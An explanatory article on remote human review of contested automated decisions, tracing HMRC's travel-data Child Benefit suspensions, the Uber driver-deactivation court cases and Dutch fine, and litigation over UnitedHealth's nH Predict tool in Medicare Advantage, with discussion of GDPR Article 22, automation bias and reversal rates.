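# Remote human review of contested AI decisions

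## What it means to review an automated decision at a distance

In remote human review, a person reconsiders a decision about someone they never meet. Companies and public bodies now use software to decide, or help decide, who may keep driving for a ride-hailing app, how long an insurer pays for nursing care, whose account stays open and who receives a benefit. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the people affected object. A human then reviews the case, usually on a screen, from a file or by telephone. Whether this can replace a review in person depends a good deal on what went wrong with the original decision, as one family's dispute with the British tax authority illustrates.

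### One family's Child Benefit

In the spring of 2025, Ellen and Kevin Edwards took their son to Cyprus for a week. About five months later HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped their Child Benefit, a regular payment to parents, saying the boy had not come back. Cypriot officers had stamped his passport when he left Cyprus, and an e-gate had scanned it when he re-entered Britain. The parents told the BBC, in *'HMRC stopped my child benefit after going on holiday'*, that HMRC's first letter also asked for information from December 2024, months before the trip, and that phone staff did not believe them. HMRC has since restored the payments.

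The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, traced how such letters came about in its report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, a list of people who receive Child Benefit. Home Office analysts compared the list with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and sent back the names of people who seemed to have left and stayed away (in a 2024 pilot, for 12 weeks or longer). HMRC staff removed a few groups, such as claimants who had died. For the rest, they opened an enquiry, suspended the benefit at once and posted a letter. The claimant had a month to prove that they lived in the UK, with return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary of their medical record. Someone at HMRC who would never meet the claimant read whatever the claimant sent and decided the case.

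This was a comparison of two lists and did not need machine learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also counts systems that follow fixed rules as automated decision-making, and the person at the other end faces much the same trouble.

The lists had known flaws. Airline details include passengers who cancelled and never flew. HMRC used only flight data at first, so a family that flew out and took the ferry home appeared to have emigrated. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records for signs of a job in Britain before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. When HMRC widened the scheme in August 2025, it had to rely on temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. That autumn, HMRC told the BBC it was confident that it had suspended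 most payments correctly. By April 2026, it had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, with about 3% still open.

### Contested decisions and contested cases

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human signs without real influence on the result. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had made no such decisions, since staff suspended the payments and weighed the evidence. The argument is fairly good for the evidence, because somebody had to interpret the replies. It looks weaker for the suspensions, because without the payroll check staff had little to weigh against the match. Judges in Amsterdam faced much the same question about the Uber employees who checked fraud flags before drivers lost their accounts.

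A contested decision is one that the person affected disputes and asks to have reconsidered. The reviewer is the human who must then confirm, change or cancel it. The similar term "contested case" has a narrower meaning in the administrative law of many US states, where it refers to a dispute that an agency must decide after an opportunity for a hearing, often before an administrative law judge (ALJ), an official who hears disputes with government agencies. The Edwards family's dispute was not a contested case in this sense, and they lost the money without a hearing.

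### Three distances

"Remote" usually means that the reviewer is far from the person affected by the decision, but a reviewer can also be far from the physical facts or from the system and its data. Reducing one of these distances doesn't necessarily reduce the others.

The most obvious distance is between the reviewer and the claimant. The reviewer can't easily ask a follow-up question or notice that the claimant has misread the form, and the claimant can't see what the reviewer is looking at.

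The physical fact at issue in the Edwards case was where a boy was living. A meeting in a tax office would not have helped the reviewer establish this, but a visit to the house or a call to the school might have. Without such checks, the reviewer has to rely on documents and judge how well they show the fact.

The Home Office has no data on arrivals in the systems it uses for sharing, so the e-gate scan could not correct the match. A reviewer who didn't know this might well take a missing return as good evidence that nobody returned, and would be as likely to make this mistake in person as by telephone. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that reviewers should know how an organisation collects its input data, what context the system left out and what the system's limits are.

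In October and November 2025 HMRC shortened two of these distances. It brought back a simpler payroll check, which moved reviewers closer to the relevant data, and by mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments using that check. It also let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone route likely lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC found 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot ineligible but only 38% in the wider scheme, and it attributed the drop to the telephone calls. That is hard to verify because HMRC had also made the payroll check more lenient and extended the matching period from 12 months to five years. Even if the calls do explain the drop, they may have let through some false claims, helped honest parents who couldn't get the paperwork, or both.

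### The formats

In a file-only review, the reviewer works from documents and data and does not talk with the person affected. A telephone review lets them exchange questions and answers and hear each other's voices. On video, they can also see each other and hold things up to the camera. In person, the reviewer can also handle an original document or watch somebody walk. A review hearing is remote when at least one participant joins by telephone or video. The default format is the one people get unless someone asks for another, and it matters because many people never ask.

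By default, HMRC reviewed cases from the file. In the pilot it had invited claimants to telephone interviews, but few attended and it dropped the interviews. Mandatory reconsideration, the formal way to challenge a decision, also relies on documents. According to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a Child Benefit decision*, HMRC will usually change its decision only if the claimant has evidence, such as travel tickets, payslips or a letter from a school or doctor.

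A phone call can serve as a review only if the person who answers has the authority to settle the case. James Willis, an engineer from Devon who lost his payments after a short trip to Ireland for a funeral, rang HMRC expecting somebody to see the mistake. He told The Detail, in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, that staff said reinstatement could take up to ten weeks from the day his documents arrived. Willis had reached a human, but the review would still be done on paper. A few weeks later, under the new rules, the person answering the same sort of call had the authority to settle the matter.

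### What the reviewer has to find out

Disputes also differ in what would settle them, and distance may matter differently for each kind:

- An error in a record. The travel data missed a return journey. The reviewer needs other records, and some understanding of how the faulty one came about. Meeting the claimant ought to add little, except that the claimant often knows exactly where the gap is.
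- A physical fact. Does the child live at this address? Can this patient climb stairs? Is the face in the photograph the account holder's? Somebody has to look, and the open question is when a picture or a video link is good enough.
- A person's truthfulness. A parent says over the telephone that the family never moved abroad, and has no documents. The reviewer must decide whether to believe it. This is where people feel most strongly that a meeting helps, although the feeling rests on an assumption that we judge honesty better face to face.
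- How a rule applies. Child Benefit normally requires a claimant to be "ordinarily resident" in the UK, with exceptions for some people who work or settle abroad. Both sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about the result. A written argument might serve as well as a spoken one, at least for somebody who writes easily.

Real cases mix these, and organisations sometimes mistake one for another. Michael Boylan told The Detail that his family flew from London to France and came home by ferry. The error was in a record, and HMRC could have looked for a payroll entry, but it asked the family to prove a physical fact, their residence, with papers that included a letter from an overworked doctor. A woman in Northern Ireland, quoted in The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport*, said her tax records would show that she worked there, but she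 still had to fill in the 12-page form. Families like hers had often flown back to Dublin and driven home over a border without routine passport checks, as the BBC explained in *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*, and a better interview would not have filled that gap in the records.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal rule on human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. (Britain now has its own version, so the EU text does not govern the Edwards case.) Article 22, as quoted in Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate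 a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain "suitable" safeguards, which the Article does not list. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

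Lazcoz and de Hert distinguish a human who takes part before the decision is final from one who steps in afterwards on request. Review of a contested decision is usually the second kind. The Article doesn't specify a format, so on a literal reading, a person could express their point of view in a text box, and a clerk reading it could count as human intervention.

Much therefore depends on whether the review is meaningful, meaning that the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change the result. Time is the easiest to overlook. The AEPD imagines an official who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or 21 pages a minute.

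The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR may change. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A Council draft from May rewrote Article 22 but kept the "right not to be subject" formula, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) by Barczentewicz, a critic who wants looser rules. The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that negotiations with the European Parliament would begin only once its members had agreed their own position, so the existing text still applies.

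### Automation bias and reversal rates

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced readers. Reviewers of contested decisions are exposed to the same bias because the file opens with the machine's answer. One way to measure it is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

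Organisations more often publish a reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. This rate can mislead about both the original decisions and the quality of the review. Suppose an agency stops 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty people appeal, including 40 whose payments were wrongly stopped. A perfect reviewer reverses those 40 decisions, a rate of 80%, although the agency's true error rate is 10%. A lazy reviewer who reverses only five of those 40 produces a reversal rate of 10%, which matches the true error rate but leaves 35 people wrongly without their payments.

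Appealed decisions aren't a random sample of all decisions because people choose whether to appeal. They are more likely to appeal when they are sure they are right, when the money matters to them and when they can cope with the form. Some people never open the letter. HMRC's figures are unusual because it pursued an outcome for every suspended claim, but claimants who didn't reply within the month could still lose the benefit. The later payroll check could help employees who had never replied, but not self-employed people, whom the payroll system doesn't cover. So the 38% whom HMRC classed as ineligible may well include some eligible people who didn't reply.

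### Borrowing evidence from hearings

Few studies have compared reviewers who meet the person with reviewers who don't, using the same AI outputs. Researchers have done much more work on bail, deportation, family, criminal and benefits hearings that have moved to telephone or video, and that evidence has to be applied to AI review by analogy.

Remote court hearings differ from remote review of automated decisions in several ways. A judge in a remote hearing normally hears from the parties and may have lawyers to point out what is missing, while a reviewer at a company may be alone with a file and work for the organisation that made the decision. The judge also doesn't have to start from a machine's decision, so studies of hearings reveal little about automation bias. Those studies mostly examine what people lose by not being in a courtroom. But for somebody in Willis's position, the realistic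 alternative to a telephone call was a 12-page form, and HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in its busiest week, too many to give everybody a courtroom hearing. Video could be worse than a hearing in person and still be much better than what most people with a contested automated decision now get.

Accuracy is also hard to measure. Studies of hearings can usually only compare outcomes, such as how high judges set bail or how often people win, not establish which outcomes were correct. For many bail decisions it isn't even clear what a correct amount would be, whereas there is a definite answer to whether the Edwards boy came home from Cyprus in May 2025.

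## Uber's driver deactivations and the reviewers who checked them

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers, from Britain and Portugal, went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that a computer had fired them. Uber answered that a specialist team of employees had looked into each case. The team worked in a different country from the drivers, so the case is a good test of how much distance mattered to the judges.

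### The software, the team and the message

Uber described a two-step process. A program called ERAF searched for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then decided the case, and their protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, reports that Uber deactivated a driver only if both employees agreed. On paper that is a decent safeguard, since either employee could block a deactivation.

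The team was based in Kraków, Poland. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which relies heavily on the drivers' campaign, reported that Uber decided in Kraków to dismiss the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, also places the team there. The employees received the software's fraud signal. It is unclear what else they looked at, because Uber described the protocols to the court but never explained how the employees had influenced these particular decisions.

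Three of the drivers apparently never heard from the team. Uber's messages to them alleged fraud without giving specifics. The message to the other driver, whom BDK Advokati call plaintiff 3, described the alleged behaviour. Uber had also interviewed this driver before the deactivation. Uber told all four that its decision was final.

Talking to a driver accused of fraud can help a reviewer a lot. Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems treated unnecessary detours as suspicious, along with trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete them. Location data can show that a car took a longer route, but not whether the driver wanted a higher fare or was avoiding a closed road. A reviewer in Kraków can ask the driver by telephone. A reviewer who doesn't ask may have little to add to the software's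 findings, wherever they work.

### The District Court accepts the review

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not fully automated its deactivation decisions, so the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions did not apply. The court ruled this way mostly because the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, considered the result clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions, but the court had relied on Uber's own account of what that team did.

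A few weeks earlier, the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers in a default judgment, because Uber did not appear. Uber said it would contest that ruling, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. Neither judgment is much evidence of how good Uber's reviewers were. In the March ruling, the court did order Uber to give two of the four drivers the data behind its decisions.

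The District Court ruled against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, in the same month. Ola's computers automatically classed some rides as invalid and fined the drivers for them. The court held that these fines affected drivers significantly because they reduced what Ola owed them under their agreement, and it ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and the role each one played. The drivers also complained about Ola's earning profiles, its detection of irregularities and the way it assigned trips, but the court found no proof that these had a significant enough effect. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no European court had previously recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision under the GDPR.

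### The Court of Appeal looks for evidence

On appeal, the drivers argued that no human had intervened in any meaningful way, and the judges expected Uber to show otherwise. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in favour of three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court Chambers, the London barristers' chambers, notes that this overturned the first ruling on the point. (One of its members, Jacob Turner, advised the drivers' lawyer.)

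These are the facts that the accounts of the judgment give, with what each one concerns:

| Fact | What it concerns | Could Uber have fixed it without moving the team? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk team worked in Kraków | Distance | No |
| Uber did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had | Competence | Yes |
| Uber did not explain how the employees influenced the decisions | Authority and reasons | Yes |
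| The court saw no sign that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side | Contact | Yes, by telephone |
| The court had no examples or figures for cases that the team settled after talking to a driver | Contact and record-keeping | Yes, if such cases existed |
| Uber interviewed plaintiff 3 before closing the account | Contact | It did |

Only the office's location concerns distance, and it doesn't seem to have mattered much on its own. Nearly all the same criticism would have applied to two employees in London who had the same fraud signal, followed the same protocols and never spoke with the driver.

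Plaintiff 3 is the best evidence for this reading. Uber said that a personal interview had taken place before the deactivation, the driver did not dispute it, and the court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. BDK Advokati don't say whether "personal" meant face to face. The interview distinguished Plaintiff 3, who lost, from the three drivers who won. But it is weak evidence of a good review, because the interviewer may not have listened and the court had again accepted a claim largely because nobody contested it.

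The judges found only that Uber had offered too little evidence of what the Kraków employees did, not that the employees had been careless. Careful reviewers who kept no notes would probably have fared just as badly. Uber's two-person rule could have produced some useful evidence if Uber had counted how often the two employees disagreed, or how often both rejected the software's signal. Frequent disagreement with each other or the software would have suggested that they were really deciding cases. If they had almost never disagreed, they would have seemed to be approving the software's signals automatically, although a very accurate fraud detector would produce the same pattern.

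### What Uber had to explain

Human involvement also determined what the drivers could learn about their own cases. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Appeal confined this right to fully automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note. The three drivers whose review was symbolic therefore had a right to an explanation, but plaintiff 3 did not. That distinction seems odd, because somebody accused of fraud needs to know the reasons in order to respond, whether or not a human agreed with the accusation.

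For the drivers who qualified, the court required the company to disclose the factors behind the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people get around their fraud checks. The judges thought that the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information, and that refusing to disclose anything was disproportionate.

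Uber still did not comply for two of the drivers, and on 5 October 2023 the District Court found that it owed them €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days at €4,000 a day. The drivers' union ADCU describes the ruling in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Uber had sent more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the profiling or the factors the software used. It had also argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge refused to cap the penalties and suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. A driver told only that two employees agreed with the software doesn't know which trips looked suspicious or what to say about them.

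The Court of Appeal also dealt with decisions that nobody claimed to review. According to TaxiPoint, it held that Uber's pricing system affected drivers considerably because it applies to every passenger they carry, and it ordered Uber to explain how it uses profiling to set pay and allocate work. It also ordered Ola to explain how it uses earnings profiles and fraud probability scores to allocate work, which went well beyond the 2021 ruling. Human review suits these decisions poorly because a person could hardly reconsider every fare. WIE International, a foundation, has since brought a collective claim against Uber over automated pay and ride allocation, according to a document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

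Metikoš's main objection to the narrow reading was that a human often makes the final decision after an algorithm has done most of the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed part of this problem in December 2023, in its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). A lender had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave them a poor score. The applicant asked how the score had been calculated, but SCHUFA gave only general information and maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA said it had decided nothing. The Court set no numerical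 threshold for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Human approval therefore counts for less if the person giving it nearly always follows the score.

### The fine of August 2026

Besides the courts, the Dutch National Contact Point examined Uber's deactivations. It handles complaints about multinational companies under the OECD's guidelines, and in May 2025 it found that Uber's practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and effective ways to complain, according to the OECD.

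The Dutch data protection authority's case began in France, where 171 drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its headquarters in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 and announced the decision four days later. Sterling ranks it the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the law allows up to 4%.

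The fine covers conduct from 2018 to 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice on the case by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found that Uber had blocked accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, PPC Land reports.

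Uber told Reuters that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of five years and one reason for deactivation, so the total number of drivers affected must be higher, but the authority has not published a total. PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed.

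The Court of Appeal had to decide whether two employees had done enough to count as reviewers. The authority's question was easier because, by its account, nobody was involved when the blocks took effect. Its finding on fraud covers only temporary blocks, which is consistent with Uber's claim that people stepped in before permanent ones. The finding doesn't show whether those people did better work than the team the Court of Appeal had examined.

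The decision suggests that the timing of a review matters. A driver can't earn anything through Uber during a temporary block, even if a conscientious employee lifts it a week later. HMRC's suspensions put parents in a similar position, but HMRC could pay the missed benefit later, while getting an account back doesn't by itself replace a driver's missed fares.

### The Dutch authority's criteria

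Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, had already set out what the authority expects of human reviewers. The authority promised a revised version later that year, but PPC Land still cited the draft and mentioned no final text when it covered the Uber fine in August 2026, so it seems safest to treat the criteria as provisional. The authority wrote them mainly for people who take part before a decision is final, but considers them relevant to review on request too. It stresses that they are not a checklist.

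The criteria fall under four headings:

- Human. Reviewers should be able to weigh all the relevant information, including circumstances that the algorithm can't take into account, and use their own judgment. They need the skills to make the decision and a general understanding of how the algorithm works. If no one person has both, a team can share the work.
- Technology and design. The screen should give enough information, in context, without pushing the reviewer towards an answer. A risk score in red can suggest guilt, and whatever the reviewer sees first tends to anchor their judgment.
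- Process. It matters at what point the human comes in, how much time they have, whether they can overrule the algorithm in practice and whether they have support from colleagues.
- Governance. The organisation remains responsible for the result and shouldn't pass the blame to individual reviewers. It should write down its policy, train reviewers and keep testing whether their involvement makes a difference.

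Much of the draft explains why formal power isn't enough. The authority cites the Polish public employment service, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made to a profile, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. But an organisation that never examines its reviewers' work can't know whether they are any good. The authority suggests giving reviewers feedback on accuracy without punishing honest mistakes, and it admits that monitoring can make people less willing to challenge the software.

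Several of the authority's suggestions would have helped to answer the question that Uber could not. An organisation can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, though the authority treats that number as a starting point for further investigation. It can test reviewers with deliberately misleading data or outputs. It can add random people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume everybody in the queue is suspicious. It can also have reviewers decide some cases before they see any output and then compare the answers. The Kraków team, for example, could have given two employees a driver's trip records without the fraud flag to see whether they found any fraud.

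The safeguards also need to reach people who don't know about them. According to PPC Land, research that the authority published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in when a computer decides about them.

The draft doesn't require the reviewer to meet the person affected. It comes closest to discussing distance in an example of a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home and now has only an online form. The authority recommends letting the reviewer depart from the form when a family's situation is too complicated for it, but doesn't propose bringing back the visits. It notes that a reviewer may need to contact someone about a gap in the data, such as an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. It also warns that such an investigation can affect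 people significantly and that they can experience a request for more information as a burden, as the parents who had to gather papers for HMRC probably did.

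## Algorithmic coverage denials in Medicare Advantage

A doctor who reviews nursing care for an American health insurer has to judge how well a patient functions physically now, whereas Uber's risk team had to work out what a driver had done. The doctor normally works from a file, and the nurses and therapists who see the patient every day may disagree with the doctor's judgment.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mostly for people over 65. Members can choose to get their coverage from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. That programme had 33 million members in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. The private plans control costs partly by requiring approval before they pay for a service (prior authorisation) and partly by checking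 during long stays whether the patient still qualifies. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that 95% of members in 2026 have a plan that requires prior authorisation for a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physiotherapy to people who have just left hospital. An average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, so a few days more or less noticeably affect the payer's costs.

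### What nH Predict forecasts

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for UnitedHealth's plans and some other insurers. Its forecasting software is called nH Predict. Patients and families who are suing UnitedHealth describe it in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). They say it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates how much care the patient will need and when they should go home.

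UnitedHealth's lawyers gave a fairly similar description in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The two sides disagree about what happens next. In the company's account, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, deals with the facility, the patient and the family, and uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose the dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies. Coordinators may approve more days but not refuse them. They pass doubtful cases to a medical director, a doctor who decides from the patient's clinical information and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict. In early 2026 naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays and 122 medical directors.

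Letting only doctors refuse care is sensible, but it means that the denials patients contest are made by someone working from other people's notes, while an employee who has dealt with the patient can only approve care.

The forecast could also affect the coverage decision even if no medical director sees it. If nH Predict expects a patient to leave on day 17, the coordinator will probably schedule a coverage check for about then, and the insurer can stop paying at each check. A patient with a longer forecast might not have a check for another week.

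### Glennette Kell's leg

In August 2023 Glennette Kell, a UnitedHealth member in Oregon, fell and overextended an artificial knee, which damaged an artery. Surgeons immobilised the leg with an external frame. Her doctor recommended about three months in a nursing facility, and she moved into one on 30 August. On 14 September UnitedHealth told her that she no longer met the guidelines for staying, and according to the complaint it would stop paying two days later. The complaint includes no forecast for Kell. The plaintiffs say staff rarely let patients or their doctors see the algorithm's forecasts, calling them proprietary.

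Kell appealed to KePRO, a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), one of the independent bodies that review these decisions for Medicare. On 27 September, the day after she received a second denial letter, KePRO found that ending skilled nursing was not appropriate and restored her coverage. UnitedHealth notified her again on 5 October, and KePRO sided with the insurer on 10 October and again on a second review two weeks later. The complaint says Kell still could not walk. She paid about $10,000 herself, and surgeons removed the frame in November. Her doctor then recommended another nursing facility, but she went home because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse to cover it.

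UnitedHealth's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms the notice of 14 September and the first appeal. It denies that Kell was unfit to go home and says the company lacks the information to confirm what she paid.

KePRO's decisions might both be right. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, in practice, can get it only there. Somebody with a leg in a frame may need a lot of help but little daily physiotherapy. Kell's dispute was therefore partly about her physical condition and partly about how the rule applied to it, and a visit from the reviewer would have helped mainly with the first. Kell also says that after each denial she asked UnitedHealth to name the doctor responsible and it refused, which would have left her own doctor with no one to call.

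### What a file can leave out

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. The complaint quotes "Paralysis/Weakness" from his physiotherapist's notes. According to the complaint, his appeal was rejected on the grounds that he had no acute medical issues, fed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. The family alleges that UnitedHealth did not review the therapist's notes when it stopped paying, which UnitedHealth denies.

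Both descriptions of Lokken could be accurate, because a patient can feed himself sitting down and still be unable to stand on a healing leg. A reviewer who read the whole file carefully would have seen both entries without needing to meet him.

Frank Perry's case is harder to settle from written records. He had repeated falls in 2023, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care that December. According to the complaint, his rehabilitation had not yet reached stairs, so he couldn't climb to his apartment and had to stay in a hotel. UnitedHealth says it doesn't know whether this is true. A nursing record usually covers what the patient does in the facility and may not mention the stairs at home. His therapists might have known about them, and a reviewer could have found out by asking.

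A telephone call seems to have helped Perry that autumn, when his wife disputed UnitedHealth's refusal of inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth confirms that she contacted it and that it approved a place for him at a rehabilitation hospital, but it does not confirm the rest of the plaintiffs' account. Perry's wife is a physician, so this is weak evidence of what a call would achieve for most families.

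A conversation is not always enough either, because what the family says has to reach the person who decides. In May 2023 a naviHealth employee joined a conference call with the son and several carers of Jackie Martin, another patient in the case. UnitedHealth still stopped paying, the plaintiffs say, and Martin died three days after going home.

There is also a case for using a reviewer from outside the facility. A nursing facility earns money while the patient stays, and its staff may not want to send home someone they have looked after for weeks. A doctor elsewhere can apply the same test to everyone, but that doesn't justify stopping the doctor from calling the ward.

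### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. Citing the health news site STAT, they also allege that the company set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined or fired staff who departed from it. UnitedHealth denies the allegation about targets. In the CBS News article *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, naviHealth's spokesperson called the tool "a guide" for telling providers what care a patient may need, and said UnitedHealth did not use it to decide coverage.

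One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so any such target presumably applied to an average over many patients. An average would allow exceptions, but a coordinator who gave one patient five extra days would have to cut five days from other patients' stays. The target would also discourage coordinators from using their power to approve more care, which is the part of the process closest to the patient.

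On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed part of the Lokken case against UnitedHealth to continue (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. The other two claims are based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive", and the court will decide whether the company kept that promise, not whether it should have paid for more of Lokken's physiotherapy. UnitedHealth might still have met the contract's terms if a doctor made the decision quickly and with little information.

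None of the plaintiffs had finished the official appeals process, which continues after the QIO's two reviews with a hearing before an administrative law judge and then review by the Medicare Appeals Council. Judge Tunheim let them sue anyway, partly because later payment can't undo the harm of going without care. He also relied on allegations, which he had to treat as true at that stage, that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that neared the final levels of appeal, so that nobody could finish the process.

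The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by Judge Shannon Elkins on 9 March, set out what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. It must also give the plaintiffs contact details for the staff who helped decide on notices ending coverage for 300 members. Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines behind the tool.

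So far the judges have made few findings on the facts:

| Question | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth | The court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nH Predict decide coverage? | Yes, in place of doctors | No, only medical directors refuse care | Left for later in the case |
| Did staff have to keep stays within 1% of the forecast? | Yes, citing STAT | Denies it | No finding, but it ordered the company to produce records on coordinators' and medical directors' evaluation, pay and discipline |
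| Is nH Predict wrong 90% of the time? | Yes, judging by appeals | Denies it | No finding |
| Does a new denial follow each successful appeal? | Yes | Denies it | Assumed true when it let the case continue |
| Did the tool increase denials? | Yes | Denies it | No finding, but Elkins cited a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict |

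The Senate figure doesn't separate the software from everything else that changed when naviHealth took over the work in 2019, including the staff and their instructions.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and sets a timetable under which the trial could begin in about December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, roughly that a court can't award damages over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs, who argue that members overpaid for their insurance, objected that the request was more than a year late (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Three of the patients named as plaintiffs in April 2024 (Perry, Carol Clemens and William Hull) had died by September 2026, and their estates or executors have taken over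 their claims.

### How often patients appeal and win

The "90% error rate" in many news stories about nH Predict is a reversal rate. The plaintiffs believe that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and infer that the tool is wrong that often. They also say that only about 0.2% of members appeal, but that figure comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare Advantage members appeal much more often, though still in a minority of cases.

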